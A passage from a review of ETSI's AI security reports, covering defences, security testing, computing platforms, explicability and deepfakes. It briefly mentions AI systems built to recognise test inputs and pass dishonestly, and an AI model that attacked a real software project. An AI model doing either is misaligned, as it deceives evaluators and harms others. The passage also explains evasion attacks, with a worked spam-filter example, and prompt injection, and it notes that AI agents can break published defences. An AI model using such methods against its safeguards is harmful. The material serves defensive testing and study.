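Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e*ᵖ* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here *A* is the training process, *D* and *D*′ are any two data sets that differ by one record, *S* is any set of possible finished models, and *p* sets the strength of the protection. If *p* is 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, since e⁰·¹ ≈ 1.11. Someone who studies the model can then learn very little about whether that patient was in the data. (DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker version of this guarantee, with a small extra term on the right.)

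The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or method, which sets it apart from most of the defences in the survey. The noise reduces accuracy, however, because it also hides some of what the model should learn. ETSI calls this loss significant for large models trained on complex data.

**MemGuard** works with any type of model and changes only the confidence scores that the model gives with its answers. Models often give higher confidence scores on examples they were trained on, so an attacker can train a second model to infer from the scores whether an example was in the training data. MemGuard adds noise to the scores designed to make this second model fail, so it uses an evasion attack as a defence. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model. But the method assumes that the attacker relies on such a classifier, and it offers little protection against an attacker who ignores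 the scores and studies only the final answers.

### How long a defence lasts

ETSI's main warning is that defences can become ineffective as attacks develop, but it expects the general approaches and the reasoning behind them to remain useful. On this view, if an input filter stops working, it may still be worthwhile to filter inputs another way. ETSI (2021) repeated the warning when it publicised the report in May, and called for more research on automatic verification, explainability and new security techniques.

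The report's reference list gives an idea of how quickly attacks followed defences. A 2016 paper studied JPEG compression as a way to remove an attacker's changes from images, and a 2017 paper showed how to make changes that survive it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the probabilities that a first model outputs, also dates from 2016, and an attack had weakened it by 2017. The MagNet defence and the paper that undermined it both appeared in 2017.

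ETSI nevertheless thinks a defence with a known weakness can be good enough for some uses, because adapting an attack to it takes effort and so happens less often in practice. This is reasonable for a system that few people have reason to attack, but less convincing for spam filters and malware scanners, which ETSI itself describes as attractive targets.

Defences that rest on mathematical proof should last longer. A developer can sometimes certify that no change smaller than a given size will alter the model's answer to a particular input. This guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is, but an attacker can still make kinds of change that the proof doesn't cover, and the most exact methods work only on small networks.

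Most of the methods also come from academic research and depend on assumptions that may not hold in a real system. ETSI notes that researchers are still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with one another. For example, a company that combined watermarking with a method for removing backdoors could erase its own watermark.

ETSI does not rank the defences, though it compares a few of them and speaks well of adversarial training with PGD. It lists gradient masking, which hides the information an attacker uses to find harmful changes, as a hardening technique, but then explains that attackers can overcome it. It names accuracy, robustness and the amount of computing required as measures for judging defences against training attacks, but gives almost no figures for them. A security manager with a limited budget therefore could not use the survey to choose between defences.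 A fair ranking would have been difficult, however, because researchers had tested the methods on different data sets and against different attacks.

### The defences in 2025 and 2026

ETSI's prediction that the approaches would outlast individual methods has held up fairly well for evasion. NIST (2025) considered three directions the most promising: adversarial training, certified techniques such as randomised smoothing (which examines a model's answers under random noise), and formal verification. ETSI had described all three in 2021. NIST also notes that the first two reduce accuracy and the third requires heavy computation.

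Progress has been slower than published results suggest. According to *Auto-ART*, when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks, most of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. Larger models and more training data make image classifiers more robust, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people. Larger language models haven't consistently been more robust.

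*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) report that attackers who adapt to a defence have broken nearly all the published language model defences tested in this way. In the last of these papers, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed. The only defence that was not broken was a filter outside the model, which used ordinary software to check each response before the user received it.

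This is a limited argument for the right-hand column of ETSI's table. The filter had to stop particular secrets from leaking, and ordinary software can search for a known secret. A filter for harmful advice would be much harder to write, because such advice can take any number of forms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests more generally that lasting defences tend to depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from or whether several models disagree about it. ETSI's ensembles already relied on disagreement between models, though ETSI warned that some altered inputs fool many models at once.

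The effort that ETSI was counting on to deter attackers has also fallen, because AI can now do some of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against evasion without human help. One agent broke 13% of the defences in real research code, and another using a stronger model broke 21%. The tests used the models of March 2025, and today's are far better at long programming tasks, so the share is probably much higher now. It would be unwise to keep using a broken defence on the assumption that nobody will bother to attack it.

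Two newer kinds of backdoor are also a problem for ETSI's defences. One is built into a model's architecture and can survive retraining, and the other becomes active only after compilation. An owner should therefore test the compiled model that customers will use, although detectors that need access to the parameters may be harder to run on it.

### The reissue of July 2024

The technical committee republished the survey as ETSI Technical Report TR 104 222, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024). Its table of contents lists the same five attacks in the same order, and its framework lists the same approaches. The 96 references are the same, and the newest are from 2021. ETSI therefore added no new attack or family of defence, and no research from the three years between the editions.

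The changes to the framework are small. ETSI now describes model stealing as a violation of the model's confidentiality and data extraction as the exploitation of its vulnerabilities. It also says the listed approaches can "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control for attacks", but the table doesn't show which of these each approach does. The mistaken sentence about models that nobody can update remains.

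Large language models don't appear in the scope, the definitions, the framework or the reference list, although the reissue came out 20 months after the release of ChatGPT. Prompt injection has no row in the table, and many of the listed defences would be hard to adapt to it because they assume a classifier with a fixed set of answers. STRIP, for instance, measures variation among the classes a model predicts, and a chatbot that writes free text has no such classes.

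The committee has dealt with parts of the subject elsewhere. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) has a chapter on vulnerabilities and mitigation in telephone networks, including attacks on the systems that monitor them. The scope of the European Standard EN 304 223 explicitly includes generative AI. In January 2026 ETSI announced a report on generative AI that would cover deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. These are mostly harms people can cause by using a model, whereas GR SAI 005 covers attacks on the model itself and its training data. A developer looking for defences against prompt injection would do better to start with recent research than with TR 104 222.

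## The report on security testing of AI

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a 32-page Technical Report numbered TR 104 066, is the committee's guidance on testing whether a chosen defence works. It covers how to generate tests, judge their results and decide when to stop testing.

### A group report that never appeared

The industry group adopted this work at its first meeting, on 23 October 2019, and expected to approve the result in November 2020. In slides from March 2020, ETSI (2020) listed it as the only one of the group's five projects planned as a Group Specification, which could have contained requirements. Martin Schneider of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, led the drafting.

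The report took much longer than planned and became a Technical Report instead of a Group Report. In March 2023, ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* listed it as a "stable draft" of Group Report 003. It was still unfinished in December 2023, when the group handed its work to the technical committee. Cadzow (2024), in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, said the committee would finish "draft GR SAI-003" as a Technical Report with MTS, ETSI's committee on methods for testing and specification. ETSI published it in July 2024.

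ETSI almost certainly never published a Group Report 003, so anyone who cites "GR SAI 003" is citing a draft. ETSI's catalogue (2025) lists nine Group Reports on AI security, numbered between 001 and 013, and 003 is not among them. The catalogue also describes the group's hardware report of March 2022 as building on TR 104 066, which didn't exist until two years later, presumably because someone replaced the old draft's number with the new one.

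The text shows its age. The newest dated work among its 43 references is from June 2021, three years before publication.

### Testing without a known answer

Testers of ordinary software usually know the right answer in advance. If a shopping program adds up three items at 4 euros each, any total other than 12 euros is a fault. A "test oracle" is the rule for deciding whether a test has passed, which in this case is arithmetic.

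ETSI uses the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a test input. The developers of a spam filter, for example, know the right answers only for messages that someone has labelled, and an attacker's next message won't be one of them. A person could label new test messages, but not as fast as a program can generate them, which can be thousands in a minute.

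ETSI gives three other reasons why testing AI is different. Developers don't write a trained model's rules by hand, so testers can't check them one by one. A system that keeps learning after release may later respond differently to the same input, so earlier test results can become invalid. Because training data shapes the model's behaviour, ETSI says testing should cover the data too.

A wrong answer is also weaker evidence of a fault than it would be in ordinary software. A filter that is 99% accurate misclassifies about one message in a hundred, and its owner may have accepted that. A security tester wants to know whether an attacker can cause mistakes on purpose.

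### Ways to generate tests

ETSI begins with three techniques that software testers already used:

- **Coverage-guided fuzzing** makes random changes to existing inputs and keeps those that make the program do something new. In ordinary software, "new" usually means reaching lines of code that no earlier test had reached. A neural network runs much the same code for every input, so the tester instead keeps an altered picture if the network's internal response is far enough from all earlier responses.
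- **Metamorphic testing** relies on known relations between outputs. In ETSI's example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of *x* can still check that sin *x* = sin(*x* + 2π). Similarly, dimming a photograph of a road sign slightly shouldn't change which sign the model sees. ETSI warns that such relations can be hard to find for complex tasks.
- **Differential testing** gives the same input to two systems that do the same job and looks for disagreements. Researchers have adapted it to neural networks by using the models' gradients to search for inputs on which they disagree.

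ETSI groups fuzzing and metamorphic testing under "mutation testing". Software engineers normally use that term for planting faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) mentions DeepMutation, a tool that applies this idea to neural networks. Unfortunately, ETSI leaves out this method, which would let testers check their own tests.

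Most of the chapter is about adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. ETSI describes 20 techniques and says that 12 require full knowledge of the model and eight require none. It rates each technique for computing effort, number of queries, and how small a change it can find.

The ratings aren't always reliable. ETSI's table gives the "square attack" a low rating for query efficiency, but the text says it is high. The table rates the examples from another technique, SPSA, as high in quality, but the text says they are often worse than those from other attacks. A tester would do better to use the original papers to choose an attack.

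ETSI also sees value in a database of adversarial examples, because an input that fools one model often fools another. But a developer could prepare a model for only the known examples. ETSI warns testers to make sure that a system isn't designed to recognise the test inputs and depart from its normal operation to pass.

### An evasion test by hand

To see how an evasion test works, suppose a spam filter uses two numbers between 0 and 1: *a*, which measures how suspicious the wording is, and *b*, the sender's reputation. It calculates the score

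*s* = 2*a* − *b* − 0.5

and classifies the message as spam if *s* is positive. A known spam message has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, so *s* = 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the filter catches it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks in ETSI's list, moves every input by the same amount *ε* in the direction that does harm. Here, a lower *a* and a higher *b* both reduce the score. If *ε* = 0.1, the new values are *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, and

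*s* = 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1

The filter now lets the message through. A spammer might cause this by rewording a few phrases and using an account with a slightly better reputation.

Random testing could easily have missed the problem. There are four ways to move both inputs by 0.1, and the other three give scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which all still count as spam. In a photograph with thousands of colour values, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, whereas FGSM chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction.

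A tester who can't see inside the filter can estimate the direction from its scores. Raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.61 gives a score of 0.22, and lowering it to 0.59 gives 0.18. Dividing the difference in scores by 0.02, the difference in *a*, gives 2, the hidden weight on *a*. ETSI describes an attack called ZOO that works this way. Two queries per input are practical for this filter, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so one complete estimate would need about 300,000 queries. ZOO therefore uses shortcuts, such as estimating the most useful values first.

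The size of the change depends on how the tester measures it. ETSI uses three main measures:

- The *L*₀ norm counts the inputs that changed, which is 2 here.
- The *L*₂ norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, about 0.14.
- The *L*∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, 0.1.

The test needs a limit on the change. If the tester allows an *L*∞ change of only 0.05, the lowest possible score is 0.05 and the filter passes. With no limit, an attacker could rewrite the whole message. ETSI notes that one well-known attack, by Carlini and Wagner, sets no upper limit on the change and so always succeeds. Readers can therefore conclude little about a model from a successful attack unless the tester also reports how large the change was.

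### How an oracle judges the result

The filter has classified the altered message as "not spam". Different oracles from ETSI's report would reach different verdicts on this result.

| Oracle | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic relation | A small, meaningless change should not alter the class | Fail |
| Differential testing | A second filter should give the same answer | Fail if the second filter says "spam"; pass if the change fools both |
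| Not a number | The calculation should produce a valid number | Pass, because −0.1 is valid |

The "not a number" oracle detects arithmetic errors, such as division by zero. It can help find bugs but has little to do with evasion.

The metamorphic oracle gives a security tester the right answer only if the change did not alter the input's meaning. If the rewording had turned an advertisement into an ordinary business letter, "not spam" might be correct. ETSI defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input", which assumes what the tester needs to check. That assumption is usually safe for small changes to photographs, but with text, someone may have to read the altered messages.

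ETSI warns that the second system in differential testing may have errors of its own. Errors that both systems share are a more serious problem for security, because two filters trained on similar data might give the same wrong answer and the test would pass. ETSI says elsewhere in the report that adversarial examples often transfer between models, but it doesn't connect this with differential testing.

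ETSI also describes statistical oracles, which give a probability instead of a definite verdict. Suppose the filter normally catches 95% of spam but catches only 80 of 100 altered messages. A drop this large would almost never happen by chance, so the tester can conclude that the alterations weaken the filter, even without deciding which individual results were faults.

ETSI names the oracle problem as one of the main differences between AI and ordinary software, but its report covers oracles in less than two pages and attacks in about nine.

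### Coverage and the decision to stop

A tester can always generate another test, so ETSI describes adequacy criteria for measuring progress and deciding when to stop. Many of these criteria measure coverage. In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run. A neural network is made of basic calculating units called neurons, and neuron coverage is the share of them whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test.

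If we treat the spam filter as a network with one neuron and a threshold of 0, testing it on the original message alone gives 100% coverage, because that message scores 0.2. A tester who stopped at full coverage would not have tried the altered message.

ETSI's formula for neuron coverage appears to contain a mistake. It counts a neuron only if its output exceeds the threshold for every test input, so adding a test could never raise coverage. With both messages in the test set, the filter's neuron no longer counts, and coverage falls from 100% to 0%. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) gives the more sensible version, which counts a neuron if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one input. ETSI credits its formula to the 2017 paper that introduced neuron coverage, so the mistake may not be ETSI's own.

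Other measures are based on the range of each neuron's output. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides the range seen in training into *k* equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Suppose the filter's scores in training ran from −1 to 1, and the tester uses four sections. The original message reaches one section, for 25% coverage, and the altered message raises this to 50%. But a harmless newsletter with a score of −0.1 would have raised it by the same amount. Coverage measures how much of the range the tests have reached, not whether the filter's answers were right.

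Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range seen in training, so neither message would add to it. Surprise adequacy measures how unfamiliar an input is by comparing the outputs of many neurons at once with those recorded on the training data. An unfamiliar input may be a good test, but the altered spam message shows that an input similar to familiar ones can also reveal a fault.

ETSI says testers should not rely on coverage alone and recommends measures of robustness as stop criteria. Local adversarial robustness is the distance *δ* within which no change to a particular input can alter the answer. If each of the filter's inputs can move by up to *δ*, the score can fall by at most 3*δ*. The original message is therefore safe as long as 3*δ* < 0.2, or *δ* < 0.067, which is why the filter withstood a change of 0.05 but not one of 0.1.

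The 3 in this calculation is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the inputs. For a single layer, ETSI calculates it by adding up the sizes of the weights, here 2 + 1. A simple bound for a deep network multiplies the constants of its layers. With ten layers that each have a constant of 3, the bound is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the guaranteed safe distance for a score of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.000003. The network may be much more robust than that, but this calculation can't show it. ETSI accepts that calculating the constant for a whole network may take a lot of computation or be infeasible.

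Testers often have to fall back on running attacks and reporting how many fail. This can make a model look safer than it is if the attacks are weak. The retests of published defences showed that stronger attacks often reveal less robustness than the original papers reported. ETSI advises testers to set a robustness goal before they begin, but it doesn't suggest any figures. A developer could therefore choose an easy goal, meet it and truthfully claim to have followed ETSI's approach.

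### Whether coverage predicts faults

Neuron coverage began as a response to a weakness of code coverage, which is that a few inputs can run nearly all of a neural network's code while leaving most of its behaviour untested. *DeepXplore* (2017) compared the two measures on ten randomly chosen inputs for each network and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how comprehensive a test was. It also found that aiming for higher neuron coverage made the generated inputs more diverse.

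Later tools raised coverage. *DeepHunter* (2018), for example, used fuzzing to increase coverage of extreme neuron outputs in one image classifier from 0.04% to 3.1%. Higher coverage is useful to a security tester, though, only if the tests that achieve it also find more faults.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined whether coverage indicates how well tests detect faults. The researchers took six combinations of model and data set and selected groups of test inputs in five sizes. They compared the faults each group revealed with its coverage under seven criteria, which included most of those in ETSI's report. This gave 210 configurations, 30 for each criterion. One criterion, based on surprise adequacy, was positively correlated with faults in only three of its 30 configurations. The researchers concluded that coverage was not a good indicator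 of fault detection.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated an earlier study comparing coverage-guided tests with gradient-based attacks. They confirmed that the coverage-guided tests were less effective, but also found that retraining a model on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had uncovered. The two approaches evidently find different weaknesses, so a tester who used only gradient-based attacks would miss some.

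Coverage is also a poor guide to which tests to run first. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* found that ranking tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient, though the paper was proposing a rival method. Researchers are still arguing about newer criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a criterion that considers the network layer by layer.

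ETSI was therefore right to warn about relying on coverage, and the evidence probably justified a stronger warning. Testers can use low coverage as a sign that part of a model's behaviour is untested, but high coverage is weak evidence that the model is secure. That makes six pages of coverage formulas seem too many for a report with no chapter on testing for poisoned data.

### Components and whole systems

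ETSI limits the report to machine learning components, although the original plan was to cover "AI-based systems". It says testers also need to check how a component works with the rest of the system, but it leaves this integration testing out of the report's scope.

The limit matters because a component can fail its test in a safe system or pass it in an unsafe one. A mail service might send every message from a new account to a second check, which would stop the altered spam even though the filter missed it. Or the filter might pass every test while another program lets messages above a certain size bypass it. Testing the filter alone would reveal neither the second check nor the bypass.

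The report also covers a narrow range of attacks. Nearly all its techniques test for evasion, and most of its examples use images. It offers no tests for backdoors, model stealing or membership inference. It recommends extending testing to the training data but doesn't explain how. According to ETSI's 2025 catalogue, the work was also meant to help show that a system met requirements for explicability and transparency, but the published report has nothing on this.

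MTS has covered some of what was missing. Its report TR 103 910 offers metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. But in May 2025, *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) described MTS as still "working out how to test AI and AI solutions".

### Testing language models and agents

TR 104 066 doesn't mention large language models. Many of ETSI's general ideas still apply to them, but the details of a test differ considerably.

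| | Image or spam classifier | Language model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical attack | A small numerical change to the input | A prompt worded to get past the model's restrictions | Instructions hidden in a web page or email that the agent reads |
| Typical oracle | The class should stay the same | A person or a second model judges the answer | The tester checks what the agent did |
| Typical result | Accuracy for a given size of change | Share of attacks that succeed | Share of tasks that end in a harmful action |

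The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input value by a small amount, but words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Attackers of language models instead try different wordings, often with the help of another model. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of an attack, because a harmful prompt need not resemble a harmless one.

The oracle problem is harder for free text. A second language model can judge thousands of answers with little effort, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. Testers can avoid this by choosing a goal that ordinary software can check. For example, a tester can give the model a secret password and search its answers for it. The search reliably finds the password if the model repeats it exactly, but would miss it if the model spelled it backwards or encoded it.

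ETSI's discussion of non-determinism covers only systems that continue to learn, but language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If an attack works in 2% of attempts, a single trial has a 98% chance of missing it, while 100 independent trials have about an 87% chance of finding it at least once. An attacker can keep trying, so a tester has to repeat each attack and report how often it worked.

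ETSI's proposed database of adversarial examples would be useful for checking that old faults haven't returned. A model that passed could still fail against a new attack, though, because attackers can adapt to a defence.

Neuron coverage has little to offer so far for testing large language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* notes that its use on such models remains largely unexplored. Longer prompts could also raise coverage without testing anything important, because a neuron in a language model produces an output for every token and counts as active if even one output exceeds the threshold.

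The restriction to components matters most for agents, because the harm they can do usually depends on what they can access. The same model might be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's email. Testers therefore need to examine the model together with its tools, permissions and monitoring. They also need to contain the test, so that the model can't attack a real software project as one did in July 2026. Testing a road sign classifier doesn't require containment, and ETSI gives no advice on it.

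Standards bodies have started to work on AI agents. In December 2025 the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, wrote to other bodies about a new technical report on methods for evaluating the security of agents. It addressed ETSI's copy to the industry group, whose work the technical committee had taken over two years earlier. The committee replied in March 2026.

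## The reports on hardware, computing platforms, explicability and deepfakes

A model can pass every test and still be unsafe if an intruder can replace its file on the server. The industry group addressed this danger in reports on hardware and computing platforms. It also published reports on deepfakes and on documenting how AI systems work, and wrote rules for trial projects.

### Hardware as protection and as a weakness

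ETSI's *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a 31-page Group Report numbered GR SAI 006, focuses on how hardware can both protect an AI system and expose it. The report covers ordinary processors and chips built for neural networks. According to ETSI (2022), AI hardware has security requirements beyond the general ones, partly because attackers can use AI against computing, storage and communication equipment. ETSI (2022) also planned for the report to cover the use of AI to protect hardware.

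One important protection is the trusted execution environment, an area of memory and processing that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine. Programs outside it can't read or change its contents as long as the chip works as designed, so a flaw in the chip could expose a model even if all the software were sound.

### The computing platform

*Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (GR SAI 009, 2023) built on the hardware report. A computing platform is the equipment and software on which AI applications run, typically a server with accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. The group concentrated on data centres and on edge computing, where a computer near the users runs the model. It divided the platform into three layers containing 19 security components. In the table, "host" means the part of the server with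 the ordinary processor.

| Layer | Contents | Security components |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, accelerators, memory, disks, network cards | For both host and accelerator: trusted boot, a root of trust, a unique key and a protected execution environment. Also accelerator isolation, fault detection and a minimal system for recovery |
| Basic software | Operating system, chip software, virtual machines | Trust measurement, integrity protection, detection of abnormal behaviour |
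| Application enabling | Frameworks such as PyTorch, management tools | Security management, encryption, attack detection, recovery of training, log protection |

ETSI lists 16 threats to the platform and another 21 to the models, data sets and training scripts on it. The framework has no measures against physical destruction, or against an attacker who gains complete control by physical means or by deceiving staff.

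### A stored model from encryption to use

In one of ETSI's examples, a user trains a model in a data centre and runs it on an edge computer. Suppose the model recognises road signs and the edge computer is in a roadside cabinet.

1. After training, the encryption module obtains a key from the security management module and encrypts the model. The company uploads the encrypted file together with the software that will run it.
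2. An administrator binds the key to one accelerator in the cabinet. The accelerator encrypts that key with its own unique key, which the factory set, and stores the result.
3. When the application loads the model, the encryption module asks the accelerator for the key. The accelerator decrypts the key in its protected environment and sends it back.
4. The encryption module decrypts the model and passes it to the application, which can now classify photographs.

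A thief who copied the cabinet's disk would get only an encrypted file that another computer couldn't decrypt. For data centres where several customers (tenants) share a platform, ETSI recommends three levels of keys. The platform's hardware key protects each tenant's key, which protects a separate key for each model or data set.

The last two steps are the weak point, because the key leaves the accelerator's protected environment and the model ends up in memory in readable form. ETSI lists reading and altering a model in memory as threats, but this encryption service protects the model only during storage and transfer. An intruder who controlled the application could probably copy the model.

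Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model by querying it. ETSI suggests adding a detection engine, a second model that screens incoming queries for malicious ones. ETSI prefers methods that need no access to the first model's internals, because a platform has to support many kinds of model. Attackers can evade the engine by imitating normal use, as they can with the query monitors in the mitigation report.

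### From framework to requirements

The technical committee turned the framework into ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), numbered TS 104 033. The industry group had already begun a draft Group Specification, which the committee converted to a Technical Specification in December 2023 and published in May 2026.

ETSI recommended secure boot for computing platforms in 2023 ("should") and made it a requirement in 2026 ("shall"). With secure boot, each piece of software that runs when a server starts checks the next before running it, beginning with code that nobody should be able to alter. Several other measures also became requirements, but detecting intrusions and checking a model's integrity are only recommendations.

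| Measure | 2023 framework | 2026 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Should | Shall |
| No remote login with full administrator rights | Should | Shall |
| Isolation of tenants who share an accelerator | Should | Shall |
| Recovery of interrupted training | Should | Shall |
| Detection of intrusions | Should | Should |
| Checking a model's integrity before inference | Could | Should |
| Isolated environment for processing models and data | No separate service | Shall |

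In Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, calls the requirements "concrete and actionable". That description is fair for secure boot and remote login, which an assessor can check. Only recommending model integrity checks is harder to defend, because a platform could verify all its start-up software, load a model that an intruder had substituted, and still comply. Replacing the model is one of the three forms of poisoning in the problem statement, and checking a signature can detect it with relatively little effort.

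The requirement for an isolated processing environment addresses the weak point in the 2023 example. In an informative annex, ETSI describes how the host and the accelerator each set up a protected environment. The host verifies the accelerator's environment, and the two can agree on a key to encrypt the data sent between them. This prevents even the platform's administrator from reading the model. But ETSI only recommends protecting the connection between the two chips, so a compliant platform might leave it unprotected.

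ETSI also recommends isolating "prompt, data and reasoning" from one another to prevent injection attacks. It thus at least acknowledges prompt injection, which it left out of the reissued problem statement and mitigation report. In a note, it suggests using separate software processes or hardware channels. Since a language model normally reads instructions and data as one sequence of text, separate channels will help only if the model also treats their contents differently.

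Another addition is the model bill of materials, a list of details about a model, such as its training data, any pre-trained model it started from, and its measured accuracy. An investigator could use it to find every product that depended on a poisoned data set. ETSI warns that attackers could use the same list to plan an attack, and suggests keeping sensitive entries private. The service is optional, and the committee deferred specifying a format for the proof that an entry is authentic.

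The specification is less clear about ordinary security. In 2023, ETSI advised platforms to fix all known high-risk vulnerabilities, but the 2026 text has no equivalent provision of its own. ETSI states instead that the baseline requirements of EN 303 645, its standard for consumer devices connected to the internet, apply to AI platforms. That standard includes rules on updating software, but ETSI lists it among the references that are "not required for conformance". An annex is meant to identify the provisions that don't fit an AI platform, but its columns for support and detail are blank. It is therefore unclear whether data centre operators are required to patch promptly.

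### Explicability and transparency

Platforms must also support the committee's rules on explicability and transparency, which began as GR SAI 007 in March 2023. The problem statement had treated explainability as mostly a matter of trust, not security. In GR SAI 007, ETSI (2023) prefers the word "explicability" and describes it as being able to "show your working". Transparency means being open to examination, with nothing hidden. A company could be transparent about a neural network's parameters by publishing them all, but nobody could explain the network's decisions from those numbers.

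ETSI illustrates the use of explicability with an AI recruitment system that filters job candidates by a personal characteristic instead of merit. The documentation reveals that this filtering is the basis of the system's reasoning. The example works if the designers chose the filter and recorded it honestly. The bias is harder to detect if the stated purpose is to find the best candidates, but the model is trained on an employer's past decisions and learns to reject women. The statement of purpose would then look harmless, and examining the data would be more likely to reveal the bias.

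The static form of explicability consists of documentation that a layperson can understand. It has five elements:

- the system's purpose and the role of AI in it;
- the sources of the data and how the developer verified them;
- the purpose of each source;
- the methods for judging data quality and correcting bias;
- the party liable for correcting errors.

The dynamic form, "run time explicability", is a service in the running system that collects evidence about its actions and the data behind them. ETSI notes that a full record of every decision could overload a fast system, so the service should focus on making the rationale clear.

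This evidence can support an investigation, but it doesn't necessarily explain a decision. A rejected candidate might learn which software version and data the employer used, but not why the model gave a low score. ETSI mentions some methods for explaining individual decisions, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. But ETSI doesn't ask designers to use any of them, so "show your working" overstates what the report offers.

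The successor, Technical Specification TS 104 224, makes four of the five elements mandatory. ETSI (2025) only "strongly" recommends the remaining one, on data quality and bias, which is the most likely to reveal the problem in the harder recruitment case. The specification also requires designers to identify which events the system logs and to publish the system's expected accuracy.

For accuracy, ETSI recommends two measures:

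Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In its example, a face recognition system at a secure building recognises 150 people, of whom 120 have a right to enter. It admits 100 people, including two who have no such right. Precision is 98/100, or 98%, and recall is 98/120, or about 82%. Neither figure measures the share of unauthorised people admitted, which is important for security. Here that share is 2/30, or about 7%. If only two unauthorised people had come to the door and the system had admitted both, precision would still have been 98%.

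ETSI acknowledges that openness can also help attackers. It responds with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for cryptography in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This is a sensible aim, but a neural network has no obvious equivalent of the key. Someone who knows the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input will fool the model. ETSI says that ways to combine openness with protection against theft are still under study, and the 2025 edition repeats this. For high-risk systems, ETSI would expect full openness at least towards official assessors, which seems a reasonable compromise.

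### Deepfakes

GR SAI 011, published in June 2023, covers attackers' use of AI. ETSI defines deepfakes as manipulated or invented representations of a person's identity in text, pictures or sound.

- **Faces:** an attacker can put one person's face on another's body, change a speaker's expression and mouth movements, or invent a face. It is also possible to merge several people's faces into one image with biometric features of them all.
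- **Voices:** text-to-speech systems read out a script in a chosen voice, while voice conversion makes an existing recording sound like someone else.
- **Text:** a language model can write messages that appear to come from a particular person or organisation.

ETSI describes the use of deepfakes to attack public opinion, personal reputations and authentication, and for social engineering (deceiving people into giving money or access). A fake announcement could move a share price long enough for the attacker to profit, even if someone exposed it within the hour. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, announcing surrender, but viewers quickly recognised it as a poor forgery. Attacks on reputations often use faked sexual videos, mostly of women. As an example of fraud, ETSI cites a press report of a $35 million bank theft in which thieves cloned a company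 director's voice.

ETSI also warns of a "duplication attack", in which many copies of one person act at once. For example, fake versions of a politician could phone dozens of colleagues before any of them could warn the others. A human impressionist could make only one call at a time, so here too AI increases the scale of an attack as well as its likelihood.

The countermeasures are both technical and organisational, with some specific to public opinion, social engineering and authentication. Detection is one technical approach, and ETSI says that language models that read text in both directions can do well at detecting certain machine-written texts. It also cites research on visual flaws in fake faces and on fingerprints that reveal which generator made an image, as well as C2PA, an industry scheme for recording where a file came from. Such a record can help show that a recording is genuine,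 but a missing record proves little, since many genuine files have none.

Detection may fail when attackers change their methods, but a good procedure can work however convincing the fake is. If a finance department confirms every large transfer by calling the director back on a known number, a cloned voice on an incoming call isn't enough to steal the money. Public opinion is harder to protect, because millions of viewers can't each check with the speaker. ETSI also cites an argument that propagandists often get a better return from ordinary editing, or from using a real clip out of context, than from AI. Its own example is a 2020 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk. A detector built only to find signs of AI could miss it.

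ETSI (2023) promoted the report as a "world-first". The committee reissued it in July 2024 as TR 104 062. The scope quoted in KIOS's *Certification and Evaluation* is unchanged from 2023.

### Smaller reports and proofs of concept

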